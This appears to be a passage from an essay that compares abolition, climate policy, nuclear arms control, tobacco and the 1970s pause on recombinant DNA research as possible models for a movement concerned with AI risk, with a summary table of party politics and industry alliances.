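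Britain and the United States abolished slavery in very different ways. Britain ended it in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. In the United States, opponents of slavery's expansion founded the Republican Party in 1854. Southern states seceded after the party won the presidency, and slavery ended only through a war that killed about 700,000 people. The party's success is evidence against the view that partisanship always ruins a movement, though few people would choose to repeat the war that brought it about.

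| Case | Should campaigners ally with the industry? | What happened with the parties? |
|---|---|---|
| American climate policy | Sometimes, but the largest alliance failed | They divided, and laws became easier to reverse |
| Nuclear arms control | It matters less than agreement between governments | Both supported the most successful treaties |
| Tobacco | Mostly not, and lawsuits worked better | They divided less than on climate |
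| Abolition | Britain paid the owners, and the United States fought them | In the United States, a new party led the cause |

All these movements opposed something that really was harmful, so they are a biased sample too. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating new diseases. They agreed on safety rules the following year and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. Hardly anyone remembers that episode as a movement, because the danger mostly went away. Anyone who chooses climate change as the model for AI is assuming that the danger from AI won't go away in the same way.
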